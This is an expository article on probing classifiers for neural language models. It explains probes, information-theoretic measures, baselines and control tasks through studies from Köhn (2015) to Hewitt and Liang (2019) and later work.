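# Probing Neural Representations and Measuring Usable Information Beyond a Baseline

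## What a probe is and what it measures

A probe is a classifier that researchers train to predict a known property of a text, such as the part of speech of each word, from the numbers a neural network computes internally while it processes the text. If the classifier also succeeds on text outside its training data, those numbers carry information about the property. Researchers have applied the method to language networks since about 2015, though neuroscientists used similar decoders earlier.

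Engineers built grammatical categories into some older translation systems by hand, but a neural network learns from examples alone, and its internal numbers come without labels. This makes the network hard to interpret. Belinkov's (2021) critical review, *Probing Classifiers*, describes probing as an attempt to make networks somewhat easier to understand by relating their internal numbers to simple properties that people already understand.

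### Representations, word types and word tokens

A language network works in layers. The first stage assigns each word a vector, a list of several hundred numbers. Every later layer computes new vectors from those of the layer below, mixing in information from the surrounding words. The vector a layer computes for a word is that layer's representation of the word.

The sentence "They record a record every year" contains six word tokens (occurrences of words) but only five word types (distinct vocabulary items), because "record" occurs twice, first as a verb and then as a noun. A non-contextual embedding is a vector that depends only on the word type, so both occurrences of "record" receive the same one. A contextual representation depends on the whole sentence and can differ between the two. In probing, a classifier that sees only the non-contextual embedding must give both occurrences the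 same part-of-speech tag, so it will get one of them wrong.

In the Brown corpus, a standard collection of American English, about 11% of word types can take more than one part of speech, but they account for 40% of the tokens, according to Manning's lecture slides *Part-of-speech tagging*. Most of those tokens still have the usual tag for their word, so guessing the tag from the word type alone works fairly well.

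Three networks recur in the probing literature. *Deep contextualized word representations* (Peters, Neumann and colleagues, 2018) introduced ELMo, which processes a sentence once from left to right and once from right to left, and produces one non-contextual vector and two contextual ones for every token. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) introduced a network that has either 12 layers with vectors of 768 numbers or 24 layers with vectors of 1,024, and learns by filling in randomly hidden words from the context on both sides. *RoBERTa* (Liu, Ott and colleagues, 2019) kept BERT's design but trained it for longer on up to ten times as much text, with a new choice of hidden words on each pass and without BERT's second training task, judging whether two passages belong together.

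Peters and colleagues used the word "play" to show what context adds. In GloVe, an older set of non-contextual embeddings, its nearest neighbours included "played", "players", "game" and "football", a mix of verbs and nouns mostly about sport. With ELMo's contextual vectors, the nearest neighbour of "play" in a sentence about baseball was another sporting "play", and in a sentence about Broadway it was a theatrical one.

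Much larger networks have since overtaken all three. Belinkov warns against generalizing findings about particular trained networks, such as these three, to whole architectures.

### The experiment, step by step

Part-of-speech tagging and dependency labelling are standard test cases for probes. Part-of-speech tagging assigns each word a category such as noun or verb, using a tag set that may be coarse (17 tags in the Universal Dependencies scheme) or fine (45 in the Penn Treebank, a hand-annotated collection of English text). Dependency labelling names the grammatical relation between a word and the word it depends on. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) uses the sentence "greed can blind love", in which "greed" and "love" are nouns, "can" is an auxiliary and "blind" is a verb. "Greed" is the subject of "blind", and "love" is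 its direct object. In "love is blind", "love" is still a noun but is now the subject, and "blind" is an adjective, so the word type doesn't reliably determine either property.

A probing experiment on such a property runs as follows.

1. The researchers freeze the network. Its weights stay fixed from here on, since a network that went on learning during the experiment would no longer be the one under study.
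2. They run annotated sentences through the network and save the vector for each token at the layer of interest. RoBERTa splits rarer words into pieces, and in that case Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, average the vectors of the pieces.
3. They pair each vector with the label that human annotators gave the token. The Penn Treebank supplies 39,832 training sentences.
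4. They train the probe on these pairs, adjusting its parameters so that it gives the correct labels as high a probability as possible.
5. They measure how well the trained probe predicts the labels of held-out sentences, which it did not train on.

The data used in the last step are not always fully separate from training. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) report accuracy on the same development sentences that they use to lower the learning rate and decide when to stop training. These sentences therefore influence the probe, even though it never trains on them directly.

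In word-level experiments of this kind, the probe receives only the vector of a single token. If it tags "record" more accurately than always guessing the word's usual tag would, the extra accuracy must come from context that the network has already encoded in the vector.

### Linear and MLP probes

The simplest common probe is linear:

softmax(Wh + b)

Here h is the representation, a vector of d numbers. W is a table of weights with one row per label, and b has one number per label. Each label's score is a weighted sum of the numbers in h, using that label's row of W, plus its number in b. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total. For BERT's 768-number vectors and 45 tags, the probe has 768 × 45 + 45 = 34,605 parameters.

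An MLP probe (for multi-layer perceptron) inserts at least one hidden layer between the representation and the scores. With one hidden layer it has the form

softmax(W₂ g(W₁h + b₁) + b₂)

where g is usually the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest alone. Hewitt and Liang's default hidden layer has 1,000 units. At that size the probe for BERT would have about 814,000 parameters, more than twenty times as many as the linear one.

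The hidden layer makes the probe larger and also lets it express functions that a linear probe can't. Suppose that two numbers in the vector are each either 0 or 1, and that a word is a verb exactly when the two differ. A linear probe would do badly on this vector because no weighted sum of the two numbers separates verbs from other words, even though the numbers completely determine the answer. An MLP probe can separate them with two hidden units, one that detects when the first number is larger and one that detects when the second is larger.

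Before training a probe, researchers choose the set of functions it can learn, such as all linear classifiers or all MLPs with one hidden layer of a given width. This set is called the probe family. Hewitt and colleagues treat it as a hypothesis about the form in which the network stores the property. Others have preferred the most powerful family available, and much of the later dispute over probing is about which family to use.

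### Entropy, mutual information and cross-entropy

The most familiar score is accuracy, the share of tokens for which the probe's most probable label is correct. Several later measures instead use information theory, which measures uncertainty in bits. A toy corpus of eight tokens is enough to define the terms.

| Word type | Noun tokens | Verb tokens |
|---|---|---|
| record | 3 | 1 |
| song | 1 | 0 |
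| sing | 0 | 3 |
| All | 4 | 4 |

Entropy measures how uncertain the tag T is before anything is known about the token:

H(T) = −Σ p(t) log₂ p(t)

The sum runs over the tags, and p(t) is the share of tokens with tag t. Nouns and verbs each make up half of the corpus, so H(T) = 1 bit, the uncertainty of a fair coin toss.

The conditional entropy H(T | W) is the average uncertainty about the tag T that remains once the word type W is known. For "song" and "sing", no uncertainty remains. For "record", the tags split three to one, which leaves 0.811 bits. Since "record" makes up half of the tokens, H(T | W) = 0.5 × 0.811 = 0.406 bits.

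Mutual information is the difference between the two, the uncertainty that the word type removes:

I(T; W) = H(T) − H(T | W) = 1 − 0.406 = 0.594 bits

If a contextual representation R always differed between the noun "record" and the verb "record", it would leave no uncertainty about the tag, and I(T; R) would be the full 1 bit. The definition of mutual information does not limit how much computation it takes to get the tag from the vector.

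These quantities depend on the true probabilities, which nobody knows for a real language. Researchers can instead measure a probe's cross-entropy, which is the average over the tokens of −log₂ q, where q is the probability that the probe gave to the correct label. A token contributes 0 bits if q is 1, 1 bit if q is ½, and 2 bits if q is ¼. Researchers also usually train a probe by minimising its cross-entropy, as Zhu and Rudzicz (2020) do in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*.

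On average a probe's cross-entropy cannot fall below the conditional entropy of the labels given its input. The excess measures how far the probe's probabilities lie from the true ones. Pimentel and colleagues use this fact to bound mutual information from below:

I(T; R) ≥ H(T) − cross-entropy

The bound holds exactly for the true averages; on a finite sample both terms are estimates.

### Why accuracy and cross-entropy can disagree

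We score three probes on the toy corpus, treating its eight tokens as the whole language. Probe A receives only the word type. It gives "record" a probability of ¾ for noun and ¼ for verb, and gives each of the other two words a single tag with probability 1 (a softmax can get arbitrarily close to 1 but never reach it). Probe B receives a contextual vector and gives the correct tag a probability of 0.6 for every token. Probe C also receives only the word type, but it gives the most common tag of every word, including "record", a probability of 0.99.

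| Probe | Input | Accuracy | Cross-entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | word type | 87.5% | 0.41 |
| B | contextual vector | 100% | 0.74 |
| C | word type | 87.5% | 0.84 |

Probe B has the highest accuracy of the three, but Probe A has a lower cross-entropy even though it mistags one token in eight. Accuracy depends only on which label ranks first, so a probability of 0.6 counts as much as one of 0.99. Probe B's cross-entropy loss is about three quarters of a bit on every token because it gives the correct tags only modest probabilities. Probes A and C make the same single mistake, on the verb "record", but the loss on that token is 2 bits for Probe A and 6.6 for Probe C, because Probe C gave the correct tag a probability of only 0.01.

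Probe B also shows how loose the lower bound can be. The bound is 1 − 0.74 = 0.26 bits of mutual information, although the vectors hold the full bit. If the probe is linear, multiplying W and b by ten raises each predicted probability of 0.6 to about 0.98 and cuts the cross-entropy to roughly 0.025 bits without changing the accuracy. A poor score in bits can therefore mean that the vectors lack the information, or that training stopped too early or kept the weights too small. Because the score in bits can change while accuracy stays the same, a difference in accuracy between two layers cannot be converted into a difference in bits, and comparing studies requires first checking which score each one used.

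### Three claims that a good score may support

Belinkov found that researchers had taken a probe's success on held-out text, by either measure, as evidence of a representation's "quality" or "readability", or of a property's "extractability", often without defining these terms. Some also inferred how the network performs its own task. There are three different claims here, and they need different evidence.

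The weakest claim is that the property can be recovered in principle, meaning that some function, however complicated, maps the representation to the label. Mutual information measures this. A high held-out score from any probe supports the claim, because the probe is such a function. A low score is only weak evidence against it, as the linear probe's failure on the two-number example shows.

A stronger claim is that the property is easy to extract, which only makes sense relative to a probe family. If a linear probe succeeds, one weighted sum per label is enough to predict the property. Success with a large MLP is much weaker evidence, since the MLP may do most of the computation itself. The claim also requires a comparison, because the property may be just as easy to predict from a simpler input, such as the non-contextual embedding. The theory of usable information, which dates from 2020,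 makes the dependence on the probe family explicit by counting only the information that a chosen set of predictors can extract.

The third claim is that the network uses the property, meaning that its output depends on that property. The five steps don't test this, because the researchers train the probe after the network, for a different task, and the network's output plays no part in the score. In the toy corpus, a probe can label "song" a noun because the vector identifies the word and every "song" in the training data was a noun, even though the network might never use the category of noun. To find out whether it does, researchers have to intervene, for instance by removing the property from the representation and checking whether the output changes.

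How much this limitation matters depends on what the probe is for. Explaining a particular prediction requires evidence that the network used the information. In *Conditional Probing and Usable Information*, an essay on the 2021 paper, Hewitt argues that extractability is worth knowing in its own right, because other people will adapt the same network to new tasks and may never look at its original predictions.

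## 2015 to 2018: the first probes and their baselines

The first probing studies of language networks tested which properties a network learns without being trained on them. Probes predicted many properties with high accuracy, from part of speech to the latitude of a country. Those accuracies were hard to interpret, because a probe can do well by learning the usual tag of each word, and can do well even on the vectors of an untrained network.

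### Word embeddings

By 2015 researchers mostly judged word embeddings by how well they matched human ratings of word similarity, or by how much they improved a larger system such as a parser. An improved parser is evidence that the embeddings helped but reveals little about what they contain. In *What's in an Embedding?*, Köhn (2015) trained linear probes on the embeddings of single words, without context, in seven languages including Basque, Hungarian and English. The probes predicted the word's part of speech, its dependency label, the part of speech of the word it depends on and, where the data marked them, gender, case, number and tense.

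All six embedding methods in the comparison did well on part of speech. Skip-gram, which learns a word's vector by predicting its neighbours, reached 94.4%. Köhn chose linear probes partly because an accurate one implies that the words of each class lie mostly in a single convex region of the vector space, meaning that a straight line between any two points in the region stays inside it.

Gupta, Boleda and colleagues (2015), in *Distributional vectors encode referential attributes*, tested whether word vectors encode facts about countries and cities. They took 1,000-dimensional skip-gram vectors, trained on 100 billion tokens of news, for 260 countries and 1,645 cities. The labels came from FreeBase, a public database of facts. For countries, it supplied 707 numeric attributes, such as fertility rate in 1994, and 247 yes-or-no attributes, such as World Bank membership. For each attribute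 they fitted a logistic regression, which is a linear probe with a single output. They trained it on 60% of the countries and tested it on countries held out from training.

| Attributes | Score | Baseline | Probe on word vectors | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countries, yes or no | accuracy (1 is best) | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Cities, yes or no | accuracy (1 is best) | 0.97 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
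| Countries, numeric | rank error (0 is best) | 0.35 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Cities, numeric | rank error (0 is best) | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.21 |

The baseline always predicts the more common answer, or the average for a numeric attribute. Rank error is the typical distance between a country's predicted and true place in the ranking, as a fraction of the list's length. The upper bound comes from giving the same regression the FreeBase attributes themselves as input, so it only has to learn to copy them.

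An accuracy of 0.99 for cities is only two points above the baseline. Most cities lack most attributes (each American county, for example, is a separate attribute), so a predictor that always answers "no" is right 97% of the time but useless. Gupta and colleagues therefore also computed F-scores, which don't count correct "no" answers. For countries, the F-score was 0.13 for the baseline, 0.51 for the probe and 0.77 for the upper bound, a much clearer gain than the four points in accuracy.

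### Translation models, image classifiers and sentence vectors

Shi, Padhi and Knight (2016) moved from word embeddings to the internal vectors of a translation network, and used them to predict syntactic properties of the English source sentence. Belinkov, Durrani and colleagues (2017), in *What do Neural Machine Translation Models Learn about Morphology?*, extended this to languages with richer word forms, such as Arabic and Czech. Their networks were two-layer LSTMs, which read a sentence one word at a time and update an internal vector at each step. An encoder reads the source sentence and a decoder writes the translation. Belinkov and colleagues trained the networks on transcripts of TED talks, froze them, and then trained an MLP probe on the vector of each word. The probe had one hidden layer, typically of 500 units.

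The Arabic probe, trained on half a million hand-tagged tokens with 42 tags, reached 80.3% accuracy on an encoder that treats words as indivisible units and 93.7% on one that builds them from characters. Both encoders came from Arabic-to-English systems. In a similar comparison on an Arabic-to-Hebrew system, the character-based encoder's advantage was 14.3 points overall and 37.6 points on words missing from the training data. This advantage makes sense for Arabic, which marks definiteness with a prefix and often marks plurals with a suffix.

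The comparison of layers had more influence on later work. In every language pair Belinkov and colleagues tried, part-of-speech accuracy rose from the word vectors to the first encoder layer, which can use context, and then fell at the second. Yet adding the second layer improved the translations. The researchers suggested that lower layers mainly represent word structure and higher layers mainly represent meaning.

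Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, found a different pattern in vision. Their probes predicted the image category that the network itself was trained to output. In ResNet-50, an image classifier, the probe's error fell from 99% on the raw image to 94% after the first block of layers and 31% after the last, with almost no increases along the way.

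At first sight this conflicts with information theory. Each layer computes its output from the layer below, so it cannot hold more information about the category than that layer did. The data processing inequality states this formally: if Z depends on X only through Y, then I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y). Alain and Bengio concluded that the deeper layers make the category easier for a linear classifier to extract, without adding any information. (For a single word in a sentence the inequality is less restrictive, since a layer can bring in information from the vectors of other words.)

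Other researchers probed vectors that represent a whole sentence. Adi and colleagues (2016) used them to predict properties such as word order, and Conneau and colleagues (2018) assembled a larger set of tasks, including predicting the tense of the main verb.

### Why neither a high nor a low score is safe to interpret

Belinkov and colleagues said they used the probe's accuracy as a proxy for the quality of the representation. On that reading, a high score means the network has learned the property, and a low score means it either never learned the property or discarded it before the layer being probed.

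A probe can score well on one property because the vector holds another property that correlates with it. In Gupta and colleagues' study, the probe predicted a country's telephone calling code with a rank error of 0.12, against a baseline of 0.27. But calling codes follow geography (those beginning with 2 are mostly African, and those beginning with 4 belong to western and northern Europe), so a vector that holds only a country's rough location would be enough for a good score. On the numeric ISO code, which roughly follows alphabetical order, the probe did worse than the baseline (0.26 against 0.23). In language, the most obvious correlated property is the identity of the word.

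Low scores can also mislead, because the failure may lie with the probe or its training data. In the same study, the regression had a rank error of 0.14 on countries even when its input included the correct answers. With only about 156 training countries and hundreds of correlated attributes, it did not fully learn to copy those answers. Some of its error when predicting from word vectors may have the same cause.

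Belinkov and colleagues also tested an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its own input. It reproduced Arabic test sentences almost perfectly, so the words must have passed through it in some form, but its vectors gave worse tagging scores than those of the translation networks. The information may have been in a form the probe could not use, or the network may have stored it somewhere other than in that word's vector. The fall at the second encoder layer calls for the same caution. It shows that part of speech was harder for the probe to predict there, but Belinkov and colleagues tested no property of meaning in these experiments and only hypothesized that higher layers focus on meaning.

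### What to compare a score with

Raw accuracy is hard to interpret, so researchers began to report it next to other scores. The majority baseline, which gives every word the most common label in the training data, is the easiest to beat. Köhn defined the gain from an embedding as the probe's accuracy minus this baseline. Beating the baseline shows that the input is related to the property, but the identity of the word alone could explain the gain.

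Non-contextual embeddings are a stricter baseline, because contextual vectors must provide information beyond each word type's usual tag to beat them. Researchers can also skip the embedding and assign each word its most frequent tag in the training data.

Köhn used the same lookup of each word's most frequent tag as an upper bound, because a probe that sees only the word type must give every occurrence of a word the same label. The bound is approximate because Köhn left out words that did not occur in training. Assigning the most frequent tag therefore gives close to the best possible result for non-contextual embeddings, but a contextual representation that only matches this result has shown no benefit from context.

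An untrained network has the same architecture as the network under study, but its weights are still at their random starting values. Conneau and colleagues used one as a baseline for sentence vectors and found that it beat many trained networks on several tasks, including predicting which words a sentence contains. Alain and Bengio had found a similar effect with handwritten digits: passing the images through untrained layers cut the probe's error from 8% to 2%. Random layers keep much of their input and combine it in ways that happen to help a linear probe. If a trained network scores no higher than an untrained one, its score is no evidence of anything it learned in training.

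### Zhang and Bowman's untrained encoder

Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, asked which training task teaches a network the most syntax. Earlier comparisons had often varied the training data along with the task, so Zhang and Bowman trained LSTMs of similar size on text from the same source for four tasks: translation, predicting the next word (language modelling), predicting neighbouring sentences, and reproducing the input. The language model joined the vectors of two networks, one reading forwards and one reading backwards, much like ELMo.

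The probe was an MLP with 1,000 hidden units. It predicted the Penn Treebank's part-of-speech tags and 1,327 supertags, which describe how a word combines with its neighbours. A transitive verb's supertag, for instance, shows that the verb needs a noun phrase on each side to make a sentence. Supertags depend much more on context than parts of speech do.

Language modelling gave the best results. After training on one million sentences, the language model scored 96.4% on part-of-speech tagging, while the best translation encoder scored 96.0% after training on five million. Zhang and Bowman noted that the test may favour language models a little, since both language modelling and tagging require one prediction per word.

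The untrained encoder did surprisingly well. Its weights were random numbers between −0.1 and 0.1, but with a probe trained on all the labelled data, it came within about three points of the best language model on part of speech. Zhang and Bowman then repeated the experiment with a random 10% and 1% (roughly 400) of the labelled sentences. The table gives accuracies for the first layer above the word embeddings, and its language model was trained on 63 million sentences.

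| Property and share of labelled data | Most frequent tag (%) | Untrained encoder (%) | Language model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, all | 89.9 | 93.7 | 96.7 |
| Part of speech, 10% | 88.6 | 90.5 | 96.0 |
| Part of speech, 1% | 81.8 | 74.5 | 94.8 |
| Supertag, all | 71.6 | 85.4 | 93.0 |
| Supertag, 10% | 68.3 | 77.0 | 90.1 |
| Supertag, 1% | 62.3 | 60.9 | 83.9 |

When the probe had less training data, the language model's lead over the untrained encoder on part-of-speech tagging grew from 3 points to 20, and the untrained encoder fell below the simple lookup. Zhang and Bowman attributed this to memorisation. An untrained LSTM still mixes the surrounding words into each position's vector, so a large probe with enough examples can learn which combinations of words go with which tags. A training set of 400 sentences contains too few combinations for this.

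The word embeddings behaved in the same way. With all the data, probes predicted part of speech with about 90% accuracy from both random and trained embeddings, because a probe could learn the tag of each random vector separately. With 1% of the data, accuracy was 79% with random embeddings and 90% with the language model's embeddings. Training presumably gives similar vectors to words that behave alike, so what the probe learns about one word carries over to others.

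Zhang and Bowman tested the explanation by training the same kind of probe to identify a nearby word, such as the one two places to the left, from the vector at a given position. Every trained network did worse at this than the untrained one. A better record of the neighbouring words therefore can't explain why trained networks did better at tagging, and Zhang and Bowman took the result as confirmation that training had produced real syntactic features.

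The evidence for that is good but incomplete. The probe only had to name words that occur between 100 and 1,000 times in the corpus, about 1,000 words in all. This leaves out the most frequent words, such as "the" and "of", which are among the best clues to the tag of the next word. A trained network could have kept a better record of those words in particular. The result also compares trained networks with untrained ones, so part of a probe's score on a trained network may still come from memorisation. Hewitt and Liang's control tasks of 2019 test for that by giving the probe random labels to learn.

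### Baselined probing and the layers of ELMo

The usual way to combine a score with its comparison is to subtract. Baselined probing reports

Perf(representation) − Perf(baseline)

where Perf is the performance of a probe on the given input, measured for instance by accuracy. Köhn's gain over the majority class was an early form of it, and non-contextual embeddings later became a common choice of baseline.

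The measured gain depends heavily on the baseline. On supertags, the language model's advantage over choosing each word's most frequent tag stays at about 21 or 22 points whether the probe trains on all the data or on 1% of it. Its advantage over the untrained encoder grows from 8 points with all the data to 23 with 1%. The first comparison measures what the vectors add to the identity of the word, and the second measures what training adds to the architecture. A report of "gain over baseline" should therefore name the baseline and the amount of training data.

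Subtracting a baseline also can't settle a comparison between two layers. If both layers have the same baseline, the one with the higher raw score still has the higher gain. This matters for the well-known finding by Peters and colleagues that ELMo's first contextual layer gave better part-of-speech accuracy than its second. The finding matched what Belinkov and colleagues had seen in translation networks, and seemed to support the idea that networks represent syntax in lower layers than meaning.

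Zhang and Bowman also found that the first layer beat the second on part of speech in most networks, but the same was true of their untrained encoder, by 93.7% to 90.5%. They concluded that the pattern may come from the architecture of stacked LSTMs rather than from anything the network learned. In their bidirectional language models, the models in the study most similar to ELMo, the two layers were about equal. Hewitt and colleagues reopened the question in 2021, after showing that baselined probing can miss information when the representation lacks something that the baseline already supplies.

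### The non-contextual baseline in 2026

Non-contextual embeddings remain a standard comparison. In *'Layer su Layer'*, Gorzoni, Pannitto and Masini (2026) studied an Italian pattern in which a noun repeats around a preposition, as in "porta a porta" (door to door). They trained linear probes on each layer of four BERT-type models to distinguish 1,281 real examples from 989 lookalikes. Their baseline was a linear probe on FastText vectors, which are non-contextual embeddings that take account of parts of words.

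No noun appeared with the same label in both training and test data, so the probe could not succeed by memorising nouns. The FastText baseline still scored well above chance, and the contextual vectors outperformed it only in the middle to late layers. Without the baseline, a reader could easily have taken the early layers' high accuracy as evidence that they encode the construction.

In a second task, the probe had to tell apart three meanings of the pattern, and how it compared with the baseline depended heavily on how the baseline was built. One of the meanings, accumulation, requires a plural noun. When Gorzoni and colleagues built the baseline from the noun as it appears in the text instead of its dictionary form, the baseline improved substantially, and the BERT-type models passed it only in their highest layers. The contextual vectors had a clearer advantage when the probe had to recognise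 a familiar meaning with prepositions absent from its training data. In that test, the baselines dropped sharply, while accuracy on the late layers stayed high.

Gorzoni and colleagues also reran the experiments on English data from an earlier study that had used GloVe as its baseline. GloVe and FastText scored quite differently at recognising the construction, so the apparent contribution of context depends partly on which non-contextual embeddings the researchers choose.

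## 2019: control tasks and the memorising probe

Baselines such as non-contextual embeddings change the probe's input and keep the labels. At EMNLP-IJCNLP 2019, Hewitt and Liang instead kept ELMo's vectors and replaced the real labels with random ones, assigning one to each word type. A probe can learn such labels only by memorising them. Some popular probes learned them almost as well as real part-of-speech labels, which made their high scores on the real task harder to interpret.

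### Whether the network or the probe has learned the task

If a representation preserves the whole sentence, a powerful enough probe with enough training data can learn anything a classifier could learn from the sentence itself. In a companion essay, *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, Hewitt compares this to training an image classifier on a camera's pictures. The classifier's success would not show that the camera had learned to recognise objects.

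The essay also gives a toy example in which linguists distinguish three parts of speech, Q, R and S, but a network sorts words into only two classes, putting R and S together. A probe given only the network's two classes will confuse R with S, and these errors show that the network doesn't make the distinction. But real vectors usually also identify the word. A probe that can pick out the word will learn from the labelled data which words are R and which are S, and will score highly even though the network doesn't distinguish them.

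A comparison with an untrained network doesn't measure how many arbitrary decisions the probe can memorise from the vectors.

### Building a control task

Hewitt and Liang built their control task for part-of-speech tagging as follows.

1. They took every word type in the corpus and drew one of the 45 Penn Treebank tags for it at random. The chance of drawing a tag was its share of the tokens in the real annotation, so the random labels had roughly the same overall frequencies as the real ones.
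2. They relabelled every token with the tag of its word type, whatever the context, in both the training and the held-out sentences.
3. They trained a new probe from the same family, with the same settings and on the same vectors, to predict the random tags.
4. They measured its accuracy on the held-out sentences.

In the toy corpus of "record", "song" and "sing", the draw might make "record" a verb and make "song" and "sing" nouns. All four tokens of "record" then count as verbs, including the three that are really nouns. Nothing about "song" helps the probe predict the tag of "sing", because each word's tag is drawn independently. The network can't have learned these tags in training either, because they didn't exist then.

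The best possible score depends on how many held-out tokens have a word type that occurred in training. A probe can get all of those tokens right, but can only guess on the rest.

The second control task accompanies dependency edge prediction, in which the probe must find the word that a given word depends on, known as its head. The possible answers are positions in the sentence, so their number varies with its length, and a fixed random position would not work. Hewitt and Liang instead gave each word type one of three rules, with equal probability: attach to yourself, attach to the first word, or attach to the last word. In "greed can blind love", a draw could look like this:

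| Word | Real head | Random rule | Control answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| greed | blind | last word | love |
| can | blind | itself | can |
| love | blind | first word | greed |

The main verb, "blind", has no head in the sentence, and Hewitt and Liang leave it out of the scoring. They also score each word separately, so the predicted links don't have to form a tree.

A probe for this task needs the vectors of the whole sentence. The simplest one they tried is bilinear. For a word with vector hᵢ, it gives every candidate head hⱼ the score

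hⱼᵀ A hᵢ + b

where the table of weights A and the number b are what the probe learns. A softmax then turns the scores into probabilities over the positions. The MLP version joins the two vectors and passes them through one or two hidden layers to get the score.

Selectivity is the difference between the two accuracies:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A highly selective probe predicts the real property well but is poor at memorising arbitrary labels. Alain and Bengio had compared probes to thermometers, but Hewitt and Liang preferred to compare them to craftspeople, whose results depend on their skill as well as their materials.

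### How much the probes could memorise

The main experiments used the first contextual layer of an ELMo network trained on 5.5 billion words. In the table, the two accuracies and the first selectivity column are for the default settings, with 1,000 hidden units in the MLPs and no dropout. Hewitt and Liang picked the tuned settings by hand, using selectivity as a guide.

| Task and probe | Real accuracy (%) | Control accuracy (%) | Selectivity | With dropout | Tuned |
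|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 | 29.8 | 33.0 |
| Part of speech, MLP, one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 | 4.1 | 16.6 |
| Part of speech, MLP, two hidden layers | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 | 3.4 | 15.4 |
| Dependency, bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 | 16.7 | 7.9 |
| Dependency, MLP, one hidden layer | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 | 0.7 | 6.2 |
| Dependency, MLP, two hidden layers | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 3.0 |

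(The prose of the paper attaches the bilinear probe's 16.7 to the default settings, but the default accuracies of 89.0 and 82.4 give 6.6.)

On part of speech, the hidden layer raises real accuracy by 0.1 points and control accuracy by more than 21 points. Hewitt and Liang concluded that the MLP's small gain may come from the power of the probe rather than from anything in ELMo. Even the linear probe memorises enough to get 71.2% of the random tags right. On dependencies, the MLPs beat the bilinear probe by three to five points. Hewitt and Liang took this as a sign that a bilinear function cannot extract everything ELMo encodes about sentence structure, and accepted that an MLP may be the better choice there if its settings keep it selective.

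Hewitt and Liang tried several ways of limiting a probe. Cutting the MLP's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised part-of-speech selectivity from 4.5 to 16.6 and lowered accuracy on the real task by only 0.1 points. Weight decay, which penalises large weights, worked best for dependencies. Training on fewer sentences, which had also limited memorisation in Zhang and Bowman's experiments, helped with part of speech but greatly reduced dependency accuracy. Stopping training early had little effect on part-of-speech tagging and some effect on the dependency MLPs. Each effective method worked only within a narrow range of settings, so finding a selective MLP required a search. The linear and bilinear probes needed much less tuning.

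Dropout, which sets randomly chosen numbers to zero during training, was the most popular way to restrain probes at the time. It made both part-of-speech MLPs slightly less selective and had mixed effects on the dependency MLPs, but it helped the bilinear probe considerably. Researchers normally use dropout to narrow the gap between training and test accuracy. But a word keeps its random tag in the test sentences, so a probe that memorises word types does well on both training and test sentences, and there may be little gap to narrow.

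Hewitt and Liang also trained ten linear and ten MLP probes with default settings and compared their mistakes by hand. The MLPs were better at telling whether a word before a noun was an adjective or another noun. But they often tagged singular proper names ending in -s as plural, for example "Dataproducts" or the "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." Hewitt and Liang suspected that an MLP picks up signs of a proper name and signs of a plural separately, and combines them into a distinction that may not be in the representation.

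### ELMo's two layers again

Earlier studies had found that probes tag parts of speech more accurately from ELMo's first contextual layer than from its second. Hewitt and Liang reran the comparison with control tasks and added an untrained LSTM run on ELMo's non-contextual vectors. The control accuracies below are calculated from the accuracies and selectivities they report.

| Representation | Linear: real (%) | Control (%) | Selectivity | MLP: real (%) | Control (%) | Selectivity |
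|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained LSTM | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 | 97.1 | 95.5 | 1.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 | 97.0 | 88.2 | 8.8 |

From ELMo's first layer to its second, the linear probe's accuracy falls by 0.6 points while its selectivity rises by 5.4. Hewitt and Liang suggested that a probe may identify words more easily from the first layer because it is closer to the word vectors. Since a word's identity is a strong clue to its part of speech, the first layer could then score higher without representing part of speech any better.

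With an MLP probe, the untrained LSTM scores slightly higher than ELMo's second layer. But word identity is much harder to extract from the second layer, so a probe that does almost as well there must rely more on information other than word identity. Accuracy alone doesn't show this difference, and would suggest that the second layer has learned nothing about parts of speech.

The pattern is less consistent for dependencies. The bilinear probe's selectivity was 6.7 on the first layer and 6.2 on the second, although Hewitt and Liang describe the second layer as more selective for every probe.

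These results don't show that word identity explains the first layer's lead. The control task measures how easily a probe can use word identity when no other information helps. On the real task, the same kind of probe can also use other information, and we can't tell from selectivity which information it used. Hewitt wrote in *Designing and Interpreting Probes* that the finding is consistent with the explanation but "merely reopens the question". Hewitt and colleagues returned to the question in 2021 with a measure that gives the probe the word's identity in advance.

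*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) repeated the part-of-speech experiment and reported accuracy on the test sentences instead of the development sentences. An MLP probe with two hidden layers, trained on the first layer's representations, scored 97.5% on the real tags and 91.9% on the random ones, close to the original result. On the second layer's representations, it scored 97.3% and 89.4%.

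They also tested ELMo's non-contextual layer, where the probe predicted the random tags more accurately than the real ones (96.3% against 93.7%). Ambiguous words such as "record" lowered accuracy on the real task, but the control task has no ambiguous words. Negative selectivity can therefore mean that the real task needs context that the vector lacks, even if the vector holds useful information about the word's usual part of speech.

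### Lookup tables and the value of memory

In 2020, Pimentel and colleagues objected to the lack of ambiguity in control tasks, among other things. In a control task, "love" is always a noun or always a verb, so the task hardly resembles natural language. The best solution is also trivial and has no learned parameters. It looks up each word's label in the training data and gives new words the most common label. This lookup fails only on new words with a different label. If 3% of the test tokens were new words and 85% of those had a different label, it would score 1 − 0.03 × 0.85, or about 97%.

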